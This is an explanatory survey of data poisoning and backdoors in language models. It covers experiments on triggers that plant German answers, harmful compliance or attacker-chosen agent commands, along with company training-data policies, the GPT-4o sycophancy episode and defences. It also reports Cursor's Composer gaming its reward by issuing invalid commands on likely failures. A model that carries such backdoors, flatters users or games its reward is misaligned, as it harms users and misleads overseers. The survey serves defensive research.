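*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) found that dilution can even help an attack. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples linked to a name. The examples came from a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German, but they contained only lists of numbers. A model trained on these examples alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists of the same kind, 72 percent of the model's answers to prompts containing the name were in German, and none of its answers to other prompts were.

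The added clean data reduced the poisoned share from 100 percent to 4.8 percent. Longer training did not explain the effect, because a model trained only on the poisoned data for the same number of steps still never answered in German. Similarly, in a test with old-fashioned bird names, adding clean bird names raised the share of answers in a nineteenth-century style from 8 to 72 percent.

Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation. In the poisoned examples, the trigger and the task always occur together, so the model can attribute the unusual behaviour to either. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger show that the task is not the cause. Their simple statistical model expresses this as follows:

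L = 1 / (1 + T/p + T/(K + q·c))

L is how much of the behaviour the model shows when the trigger is present. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are p and c, and q is how similar the two sets are, from 0 to 1. The researchers set the constants T and K to 1,500 and 50 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 3 percent. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 76 percent, but adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3 percent. With only 500 poisoned examples, L stays at or below 25 percent no matter how much clean data is added.

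In this model, the number of poisoned examples sets an upper limit on the attack's effect, and similar clean data determines how close the attack comes to it. The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. With the number lists, unrelated instructions did not produce the effect, and about 500 poisoned examples were needed even with 100,000 clean ones. When the share of poisoned examples was very low, adding more clean data weakened the attack again.

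Honest users' conversations may resemble an attacker's in everything except the trigger, so a developer should not assume that these conversations dilute a backdoor. But the language-model experiments used two small models and unusual kinds of poison, and Clarke and colleagues mostly trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They also note that in earlier studies that tested poison without clean data, the model learned the behaviour anyway.

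### Larger models are often more susceptible

A near-constant number of poisoned examples would be more worrying if larger models also learned bad behaviour from fewer examples. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, using 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 100 (up to 2 percent) were poisoned.

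The researchers used three kinds of poison: harmful answers to harmful requests, hostile opinions about a politician, and insecure code that the model was meant to write only if the prompt gave a certain year. Overall, larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour in the same number of passes through the data. The evidence for this was only suggestive for the code backdoor, the closest of the three to a covert compromise. In the Gemma 2 family, however, larger models appeared less susceptible.

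Bowen and colleagues found no strong evidence that the effect of model size weakens at lower injection rates. But they kept the size of the training set fixed, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the share of poisoned examples from the effect of their number. They also trained only small sets of added parameters, as many companies do when adapting a model, and full training could give different results.

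The experiments described earlier found no consistent effect of model size, although in Wan and colleagues' experiments larger models reached the same error rate in fewer training steps. Larger size therefore seems to increase susceptibility in many cases, but a developer cannot use it to predict how a particular model will respond.

### Pretraining poison after alignment

An attacker who poisons pretraining data needs the effect to last through alignment training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested four attacks on models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

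Three of the four attacks had a measurable effect after alignment:

| Intended behaviour | Trigger needed | Result after clean alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | In up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Leaked more than a hand-written attack did on clean models, above 1 billion parameters |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | Preferences shifted towards the attacker's choice |
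| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |

The gibberish backdoor also survived at a poisoning rate of 0.001 percent, or about 1 million tokens. The preference result is weaker than it looks because Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities of two given answers. A model can give a false answer the higher probability without often writing it, as with the invented facts in *LLM Hypnosis*.

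The fourth attack failed, but in the "sleeper agents" experiments of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), backdoors survived safety training. They planted the backdoors after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their attack may also have failed because their models were too weak to learn the behaviour. The models had trained on only about 5 percent of the text in a full training run, and with the trigger present they often wrote incoherent text instead of harmful answers.

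#### Backdoors in AI agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoning could produce a more dangerous behaviour, in which an AI agent that operates a computer through typed commands runs a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained versions of Qwen3 on 100 billion tokens with up to 0.1 percent poison. They used only clean data in all later stages, which were supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

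The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if it wrote the malicious command at least once. They tested two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, and the other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. These are the success rates of the more effective version of the attack after all stages, at 0.1 percent poison:

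| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These are averages over three training runs. To test lower rates, Hu and colleagues used the largest model and the rare string, with a single run at each rate. After all stages, the attack succeeded 20.0 percent of the time at 0.1 percent poison, 0.8 percent at 0.01 percent and 1.4 percent at 0.0005 percent. The 20 percent result is from one of the three runs that averaged 10.5 percent, so the other two must have averaged about 6 percent. Because runs vary this much, the results at the two lowest rates can't be meaningfully compared, but the drop from 0.1 percent is clear.

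Counting the best of 32 tries makes rare behaviour look common, as counting the best of eight did in the experiments with checkable tasks. By the same calculation, a rate of 20 percent implies an average chance of at least about 0.7 percent per try, and a rate of 92.7 percent implies at least about 7.9 percent.

The study does not test whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters, because all its training sets were the same size. Hu and colleagues mention the finding that a near-constant number is enough only as a result about simpler behaviours. A rough comparison is still possible at their lowest rate, which corresponds to 2,500 documents and about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 documents that made models write gibberish. With a harder behaviour and three stages of clean training afterwards, that amount of poison had almost no effect. The number needed therefore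 depends on the behaviour, on later training or on both, even if it depends little on the amount of clean data.

The stronger backdoor survived clean training. When ordinary text was the trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. The rate was low right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Clean supervised fine-tuning taught it that format, which made the backdoor usable.

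### Backdoors planted during alignment training

User data usually enters during alignment training, so it matters more whether a backdoor from one alignment stage survives the next. Sanderson and colleagues studied this in June 2026 with Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. They first fine-tuned the models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. They poisoned some of the refusals so that a trigger made the model comply.

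Their injection rates are percentages of the refusals only. Poisoning 2 percent of the refusals (90 examples, or 0.37 percent of the whole fine-tuning set) gave an attack success rate of over 90 percent. The number of poisoned examples is again in the range that worked on GPT-3.5-turbo, although the model, behaviour and dataset size were different.

Clean DPO and clean RLHF each then reduced the success rate to near zero. In the smallest Qwen model, even 180 poisoned examples had no effect after clean DPO. A developer who tested only the finished model would conclude that alignment had removed the backdoor.

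Sanderson and colleagues argue that the backdoor was still present but inactive. When they also poisoned 1 percent of the preference pairs with the same trigger, 0.5 percent poison in the refusals (about 23 examples) was enough for a success rate of 100 percent. Putting the whole 1.5 percent into the preference pairs gave a success rate of 92.8 percent. This difference is small, so the DPO results alone are weak evidence that the old backdoor remained.

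The evidence from RLHF is stronger. A poisoned reward model had almost no effect by itself, even when 5 percent of its preference pairs were false. Combined with poisoned fine-tuning, it produced a working backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest. The combination likely worked because the fine-tuning made the model write harmful answers, which the false reward could then strengthen.

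Later poisoning does not always revive an earlier backdoor. When separate attackers poisoned fine-tuning and DPO with different triggers, the DPO trigger had a strong effect, but the fine-tuning trigger caused only a small change. With RLHF as the second stage, the fine-tuning trigger caused no measurable change. When the researchers put clean DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned RLHF, the fine-tuning backdoor mostly did not return. A backdoor from the DPO stage was more durable and remained visible after RLHF.

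#### What kind of clean training helps

These experiments suggest that clean training tends to work best against a backdoor when it covers the behaviour the attacker wants. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and it removed or switched off the backdoors that make a model comply with them. It does not normally teach a model to avoid gibberish or a particular computer command, and the backdoors that produce those survived. The sleeper agents experiments are an exception to this pattern.

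Souly and colleagues obtained similar results. After poisoning GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German, they trained it on German questions with English answers. One hundred such examples were enough to reduce the attack success rate to below 30 percent. On Pythia, the same kind of training reduced it to almost zero.

General clean data was much less efficient. When Llama was trained on all the poisoned examples first and harmless instructions afterwards, the backdoor also faded almost completely, but only after about 100,000 clean examples. The models and behaviours differed, so the figures do not give an exact ratio. The gap is still a problem for developers, because targeted training requires knowing which behaviour to correct. Souly and colleagues say that they did not test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training.

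### Retraining on fresh user data

A company that trains on user conversations will probably do so repeatedly. Repeated training can weaken an attack or renew it, depending on how the company makes each new version of the model.

If a company trains every version from the same clean pretrained model and uses only new data, a backdoor from the last round of alignment training does not carry over. The attackers have to get enough poison into the data again. If the company instead continues training the previous version, the backdoor can remain, but new clean data may weaken it. In either case, the original poison would stay in the training set if the company kept old conversations.

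Repeated collection also gives attackers more chances. Suppose, as an invented example, that each round of clean training leaves a fraction k of the backdoor's success rate, and fresh poison then adds b percentage points. Over many rounds, the success rate settles at:

b / (1 − k)

If each round of fresh poison adds 10 points and clean training leaves a fifth of the effect, the success rate settles at 12.5 percent. If clean training leaves four fifths, it settles at 50 percent. The calculation assumes that earlier rounds affect later ones only through the visible effect that remains. The results of Sanderson and colleagues suggest that this may be too optimistic, because a backdoor with no visible effect can make later poison with the same trigger more effective.

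How the company selects its data may matter even more. If it selects conversations at random, as in the earlier estimate for hostile prompts, attackers must supply the same share of the whole collection as they want in the sample. To get 90 poisoned examples into a sample of 100,000 from 10 million conversations, they would need to supply about 9,000. The share therefore matters even if the effect on the model depends only on the number of poisoned examples in its training data.

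If the company trained on all 10 million conversations and the number of poisoned examples needed stayed constant, 90 examples, or 0.0009 percent, would be enough. The fine-tuning experiments stopped at 100,000 examples, so they do not show whether this would hold at 10 million. The attacker in those experiments could also write the answers, and a user who can only send prompts or ratings would probably need more examples.

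## What is known about deployed systems

The experiments described so far used known training sets, usually with open models. For commercial chatbots, outsiders know that user data enters training, but not how much. The main consumer services may train on conversations, though most let users opt out, and several may use rated conversations even after a user opts out. OpenAI said that thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed to a fault in ChatGPT, although there was no sign that anyone intended harm. There seems to be no publicly known, confirmed case of someone maliciously poisoning a commercial language model through its alignment data.

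### Which conversations companies may use

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default but usually exclude business customers' data. The evidence for Amazon is weaker because its written policies do not mention AI training and the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot.

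Most of those documents date from May 2025, and some of the rules have changed since. The table shows what five companies now say about their services, except for the Grok entry, which comes from a page dated May 2025. It leaves out temporary and private chats, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI do not use to train their models.

| Service | Training on consumers' chats | Can users opt out? | Rated chats after opting out | Business customers |
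|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | On by default in ChatGPT | Yes | May be used | Off by default |
| Claude and Claude Code (Anthropic) | If the user allows it | Yes | May be used | Off by default, except for feedback |
| Gemini (Google) | On by default for adults | Yes | May be used | Separate terms may apply |
| Meta AI (Meta) | Yes | Not in general | – | May use messages that customers send to a business's AI |
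| Grok (xAI) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, except some people who are not signed in | May be used | Not used |

According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, training on user data is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Even if a user switches it off, OpenAI may train on that user's sessions in Daybreak, a special access programme for more sensitive work. OpenAI says this helps strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, has a separate setting for training on additional material from users' coding environments.

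OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it does not train on data from business and API customers by default. But API customers can choose to share data, for example by giving feedback in the Playground, where OpenAI once collected customer prompts for InstructGPT.

Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. In August 2025 it told users of its Free, Pro and Max plans that they had to accept or refuse training by 28 September to keep using Claude, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). King and colleagues count the new policy as training by default. Anthropic describes training as something users choose to allow, in *Is my data used for model training?* The same choice covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, when people use it with a consumer account.

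Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training on them and for 30 days if the user refuses. A hostile conversation could therefore be available for several rounds of training. Users who later opt out can keep their stored chats out of future training, but according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting*, the data remains in models already trained and in training already under way.

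Google's rules depend on a setting now called Keep activity. The March 2025 version of its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* shows that the setting was on by default for adults. According to a later version, human reviewers read some chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones for the models to learn from. For these chats, a hostile user may be in the same position as an InstructGPT customer, who supplied the prompt but not the answer.

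Meta says it regularly adds people's interactions with its AI features to its training data. PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that users of Meta's chatbot could not opt out, although Meta offers users in the EU a form to object. In March 2026, Meta updated *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) to clarify that the company may train on messages people share with its AI features. When a business uses Meta's AI to answer its customers, Meta may also use their messages and feedback to improve its AI.

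xAI (2025) lets signed-in users of Grok opt out. In some regions outside the EU and the UK, people who use Grok without signing in have no such option. This matters for poisoning because a limit on prompts per account, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, is harder to enforce when there is no account. People who use Grok on the social network X have a separate setting, which according to X also covers training on their public data.

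#### Why ratings may count for more

If a user rates one answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if that user has opted out of training. If a Gemini user with Keep activity switched off sends feedback, Google also collects up to 24 hours of that user's chats. These exceptions hardly help an attacker, who can leave training switched on.

Self-selection could help an attacker much more. Most people probably rate few answers, so someone who rates every answer has an outsized influence on the collected ratings. Suppose hostile users produce a fraction h of all answers and rate every one, while ordinary users rate only a fraction f of theirs. The hostile share of all ratings is then:

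h / (h + (1 − h) · f)

If hostile users receive one in 10,000 answers and rate all of them, while ordinary users rate one in 100, hostile ratings make up about 1 percent of the total. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a large volume of ordinary conversations may dilute hostile ratings less than expected.

Privacy measures can make an attack harder to trace. Anthropic removes the user ID from chats and ratings before using them, and Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. A company may not notice that many similar examples came from one person unless it checks for suspicious accounts before separating the data from accounts, or keeps another way to group the data.

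### What companies do not disclose

Privacy policies describe what companies allow themselves to do, often using the word "may", so they do not show whether a company trained on a particular kind of chat or how much those chats influenced the model. King and colleagues found that only Anthropic's and Google's policies explicitly listed user feedback as a source of training data. OpenAI's and Microsoft's did not, even though OpenAI confirmed in May 2025 that it had trained GPT-4o with thumbs-up data.

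To estimate the risk of poisoning, an outsider would need to know how much user data reaches alignment training, at which stage and after what filtering. The companies' descriptions give little of this information:

- **Amount.** Meta says that it generally trains its models on trillions of tokens, but gives no share for user data. OpenAI and Anthropic list users' data among their sources, also without a share.
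- **Stage.** In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company names pretraining and post-training, the stage that includes alignment training. It says only that it may use different types of information at different stages.
- **Filtering.** In Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company describes tools that remove or obscure sensitive data. Meta mentions removing duplicates and low-quality content and applying privacy and safety safeguards.

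None of these companies describes a check for deliberate poisoning. They may well have such checks and keep them secret, since publishing the details could help attackers avoid them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company has good checks or none.

The missing details determine which experiments are relevant. Experiments with hostile ratings matter most if a company turns thumbs-up ratings into a reward. If the company instead trains a model to imitate answers that users liked, a user who gets the model to write a false answer could turn it into a training example by liking it.

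#### Disclosure laws and transparency scores

Outside assessments confirm that companies reveal little about training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure, and training data was among the topics on which they disclosed least. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, partly because 55 of the questions were new and the researchers made some of the old ones stricter.

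Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI no points on the questions that asked companies for the five largest sources of user data in their training, how they notify users, and how they process the data. A company could earn all these points without revealing what share of its preference data came from users, so a high score would not be enough to estimate an injection rate.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The official template covers user data, but it asks only for broad size ranges and limits some details to protect trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Kieran Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a collection of the published summaries, describes yes-or-no answers for each category of source. The summaries can therefore show that a company used user data,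 but not how much of it went into alignment training.

Even these summaries are hard to find. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab, reports that some, including Google's and Anthropic's, turned up only after much manual searching.

California's disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires a "high-level summary" of training data and lets developers give the number of data points in general ranges, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) describes OpenAI's filing as a short summary and Anthropic's as more structured. According to PYMNTS, both companies list user data as a general category and neither names specific datasets. xAI has challenged the law in court. CAIDP, an advocacy group,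 expects an appeals court to rule in late 2026, according to its guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

Despite these laws, outsiders still do not know what data companies remove before training or how they clean it, King said in a September 2026 interview for ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026).

### Hostile users of Tay and Gmail

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay posted racist and sexist messages within hours, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft executive, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" in *Learning from Tay's Introduction* (2016). The attack was easy to discover because Tay posted its answers in public.

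The well-known case of the chatbot Tay is limited evidence about poisoning. Journalists found that some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft's Peter Lee did not explain how much of the rest Tay had learned from earlier conversations. Tay also predates modern alignment training, so the case mainly shows that a public chatbot can attract coordinated abuse as soon as it is released.

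Attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter are closer to poisoning through ratings. Gmail users can report that a message is or isn't spam, and Google uses these reports to improve the filter. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on preventing abuse, wrote in *Attacks against Machine Learning* (2018) that groups of spammers had reported huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. Google identified at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

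The spammers could label messages but not alter Google's training process, so their control was similar to that of chatbot users who press thumbs up. They also had a clear financial motive. Bursztein describes these as attempts and gives no figures for damage to the filter, so the case is good evidence that people will try to manipulate ratings on a large scale, but not that they will succeed.

Google also had evidence of manipulation that a chatbot developer may lack. Sudden waves of reports are conspicuous, and Google can compare an email that millions of people receive with other information about its sender. A thumbs up for a slightly biased answer in a private conversation provides far fewer clues.

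### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

The clearest case of ratings affecting a modern chatbot involved no known attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

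OpenAI also suspected the update's changes to how it used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed only the ratings. It also did not say how many ratings it used, how heavily it weighted them or how it filtered them.

Even so, the account confirms that user ratings can enter reinforcement learning at a major company and that they may have contributed to a harmful change. The experiments with hostile ratings depended on a similar assumption. The case does not show that a small group could have caused the same change, because the ratings came from ChatGPT's general users, many of whom may prefer agreeable answers.

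#### How OpenAI missed the fault and then found it

OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results before the release, and a small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. This trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that had probably encouraged the sycophancy, so sycophantic answers were likely to score well and go undetected. A poisoned model could pass such a trial for a similar reason if hostile users also rated its answers during it.

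Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions.

OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days of completing the release, based on early usage, internal signals and user feedback. It changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this quickly because the change affected ordinary conversations. Few people would have complained about a backdoor that needed a rare trigger, or about a fault that appeared only for a vulnerable minority of users, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

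OpenAI said in its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could reduce the influence of people who reward flattery in the moment, but it would do less to stop an attacker who keeps returning for months to approve the same false claim.

OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch. Testing for sycophancy makes it easier to catch, but does not cover behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

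### A product that retrains within hours

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, but some products change much faster. *Improving Composer through Real-Time RL* (2026) describes training Composer, a model in the coding tool Cursor, on users' reactions to its work and producing a new version in about five hours.

Cursor reported two ways in which its model, Composer, had learned to avoid bad scores. In one, Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor originally left attempts with such commands out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures.

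Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky changes to code, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Both faults came from the company's scoring rules, not from hostile users, and both were clearly visible in the model's everyday work.

Such rapid updates let a company replace a faulty version within hours, but they leave little time for human testing and let hostile users quickly see whether their ratings have changed the model. Cursor's experience shows that a model can pick up unwanted habits from this kind of training, but it does not show how many hostile users it would take to teach the model a habit of their choosing.

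### Campaigns to poison web data

In 2026 some opponents of AI began to promote poisoning openly. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August, describes a growing online movement to make future models less reliable by feeding them misleading or corrupted material.

In January 2026, The Register reported in *AI Insiders Seek to Poison the Data That Feeds Them* that the anonymous organisers of a campaign called Poison Fountain wanted website owners to feed faulty material to AI companies' web crawlers. The organisers said that some of them worked in the AI industry.

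This campaign targets text that companies collect from the web, mostly for pretraining, rather than chats or ratings. Participants do not need a chatbot account, but their text must get through the developer's web filters. The experiments in which 250 documents created a simple backdoor are therefore more relevant here than those with hostile users. However, those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger. A mixture of unrelated errors is more likely to cause general degradation, which shrinks as the share of bad data falls.

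The campaigns show that some people are willing to spend time damaging AI models with no prospect of profit. These people could also use chats and ratings, although there seems to be no public evidence that they have done so successfully. Developers can learn what to look for from the campaigns' open recruitment, a warning that a covert attacker would avoid giving.

### No confirmed attack on alignment data

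As of December 2026, no developer seems to have publicly confirmed that a hostile user poisoned a commercial language model through its alignment training. Tay was an older kind of system, Gmail's filter is not a language model of this type, and the GPT-4o episode was an accident. The successful attacks described in earlier sections were experiments.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence that such attacks have not happened, especially if the attacker wanted the compromise to stay hidden. The public would learn of an attack only if someone noticed strange behaviour and traced it to hostile training data, and the company then published the finding. Tracing the cause can be hard, as the GPT-4o episode shows. OpenAI knew exactly when the behaviour had changed and had full access to its data, but could still only describe the likely causes.

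A simple calculation shows how much the chance of discovery matters. Let d be the probability that a successful attack would have become public by now. If there has been no report, the odds that an attack took place change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (1 − d)

To use invented numbers, suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an attack has succeeded. If 90 percent of successful attacks would have become public, the lack of reports lowers that estimate to 1.1 percent. If only 5 percent would have become public, the estimate falls only to 9.5 percent.

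The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence against crude attacks than against subtle ones. Millions of people use these chatbots and would probably notice if a model became toxic or began to write nonsense, as they did when one became too flattering. Attacks may also be rare because an attacker who wants only one harmful answer can try to trick the existing model instead of waiting months for a new version that may never include the poisoned data.

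#### Surveys of poisoning incidents

Some company surveys suggest that poisoning is already common. IO, which sells information security software, surveyed about 3,000 security managers in Britain and the United States for its *State of Information Security Report 2025*. Of these managers, 26 percent said their organisations had suffered an AI data poisoning attack in the previous year.

That figure does not measure the share of language models that attackers have poisoned. Most organisations buy access to AI models and do no alignment training themselves. Some respondents may have meant attacks on a fraud detector or spam filter, and others may have counted a malicious document that misled a chatbot when it read it. The second case involves no training, so it would not meet NIST's definition of poisoning.

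The survey also relied on managers' reports and did not examine their models or data. If poisoning is as hard to detect as the experiments suggest, it is surprising that a quarter of organisations could be confident it had happened to them. A more useful survey would ask which system was affected, whether the attacker changed its training data and how the organisation found this out.

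## Tests of defences

Developers can clean the data before training, make the training less sensitive to false labels, or examine the finished model. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but mostly on small models or against random errors. None of the tests below shows a defence reliably stopping a small, well-aimed attack on a large language model. Voting among separately trained models offers a mathematical guarantee, but it takes a lot of computation and the guarantee covers only a limited number of hostile accounts.

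### Filtering examples

The most direct defence is to remove suspicious examples from the training data. Many filters for this come from image recognition, where poisoned examples often stand out once a model has trained on them. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several of these filters on language models they had trained on preference data in which 5 percent of the pairs were poisoned.

| Filter | What it assumes about the poison | Result |
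|---|---|---|
| Spectral | Poisoned examples look different in the model's internal representations | Poisoned and clean examples did not separate |
| Gradient clustering | Poisoned examples push the model in a distinctive direction | Clusters made up mostly of poison held only 1 to 5 examples |
| High loss | The model finds poisoned examples hard to learn | Missed most of the poison |
| Low loss | The model finds poisoned examples unusually easy to learn | Found 60% of the poison in one attack, but little in two others |

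The low-loss filter, which partly succeeded, would still leave much of the poison in the data. The training set had about 42,500 pairs, of which about 2,130 were poisoned. If the filter removed a tenth of the data and caught 60 percent of the poison, about 850 poisoned pairs would remain, or 2.2 percent of the smaller set. The filter would also discard nearly 3,000 clean pairs. In the same study, 0.5 percent poison was enough for the attack to have a strong effect after long training.

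A filter's detection rate can therefore be misleading. If simple backdoors depend on the number of poisoned examples, what matters is how many get through:

poison left = p · (1 − t)

In the fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, a backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. If an attacker supplies 1,000, a filter would have to catch more than 95 percent of them to leave fewer than 50.

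### Limiting each account

OpenAI capped prompts for InstructGPT at 200 per user ID. A cap like this limits poisoning even if nobody can recognise the poisoned examples. If a company accepts at most m examples from each account, attackers with A accounts can contribute at most A · m examples.

With a cap of 200 examples per account, a single account could still submit more examples than the number that worked on GPT-3.5-turbo. To keep ten accounts below 50 examples in total, a company could accept at most 4 from each, fewer than the 6 that InstructGPT's average customer contributed to reinforcement learning. A higher cap might be enough against users who cannot write the answers.

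A cap also works only if accounts are hard to create, because someone who can open a thousand free accounts gets a thousand times the limit.

Companies can limit hired annotators in another way, by asking several of them to label the same pair. If a fraction h of annotators is hostile and the company assigns three to each pair at random, the chance that hostile annotators form a majority is:

3h²(1 − h) + h³

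With 5 percent hostile annotators, this is 0.7 percent. The same approach is difficult with thumbs-up ratings, because usually only one user sees each answer. The company would have to show private conversations to other people or pay annotators to check the ratings.

### Identifying unreliable contributors

A developer can try to work out which users to trust instead of limiting everyone equally. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta ran an early test of this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They trained a small classifier on about 200 labelled examples to recognise unsafe messages. Each simulated user supplied about ten of the examples, and in most tests half the users were trolls.

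The researchers looked for trolls by training the classifier on part of the data and having it predict the labels of the rest. They could then remove examples where the user's label differed from the prediction, users with too many such examples, or both. The table shows the final classifier's error rate, where guessing would give 50 percent.

| Treatment | Only helpful users | Trolls who flip 80% of labels | Trolls who send only unsafe text marked safe |
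|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove exactly the hostile examples | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined method came close to perfect removal against ordinary trolls. Removing whole users did less well because even these trolls labelled a fifth of their examples correctly. But all three kinds of removal were worse than doing nothing against trolls who only marked unsafe text as safe. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly due to a lack of correctly labelled examples of unsafe text. This failure matters for chatbots because a user who approves only bad answers behaves in much the same way.

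The researchers also examined 527 messages from real conversations with Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot. Again, considering a user's other messages made it easier to identify bad ones. But these users had not labelled anything, so the test does not show whether the method can find dishonest ratings.

Finding hostile users is harder when they are rare. Suppose a company drops any user if at least 6 of their 10 ratings differ from the expected ones. If honest users differ 27 percent of the time, as InstructGPT's labelers did from one another, the rule would drop 2.9 percent of honest users. If 1 percent of all users are hostile and the rule removes all of them, about three quarters of the people dropped would be honest.

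Excluding unreliable annotators can also remove honest people and determine whose view of harm the model learns. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied annotators who gave inconsistent answers, with no attack involved. Excluding the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts, and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The change may be an improvement, since the researchers argue that much of what these annotators contributed was noise.

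### Checking answers with several reward models

Chen and colleagues propose catching harmful answers that one reward model scores highly by checking answers with several well-trained reward models and rejecting any that at least one flags as harmful. They did not test this defence, and they expect it could lead to an arms race between attackers and defenders.

The benefit of using several reward models depends on whether they make different mistakes. If each of three models misses 10 percent of harmful answers and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1 percent. If they learned from the same ratings, they may miss the same answers, in the worst case the full 10 percent. Extra models also add false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 5 percent of good answers, at least one of three independent models rejects about 14 percent of them.

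Two reward models can also check each other's training data. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), each model reviews the preference pairs the other has selected and helps filter out those that look wrong. With noise in 40 percent of the data, this method raised the score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 9.94 points.

This is a large improvement, but random noise differs from a few false labels that all train the model to make the same error. Random label flips barely affected the reward models of Shi and colleagues, so a defence against random noise may protect against something that does little harm.

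### Objectives that tolerate false labels

Another approach keeps all the data but gives suspicious labels less influence. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* treats false labels as rare exceptions when training the reward model. A simple form of the idea gives each preference pair its own correction δ and charges a price λ for using it:

minimise −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) + δ) + λ · |δ|

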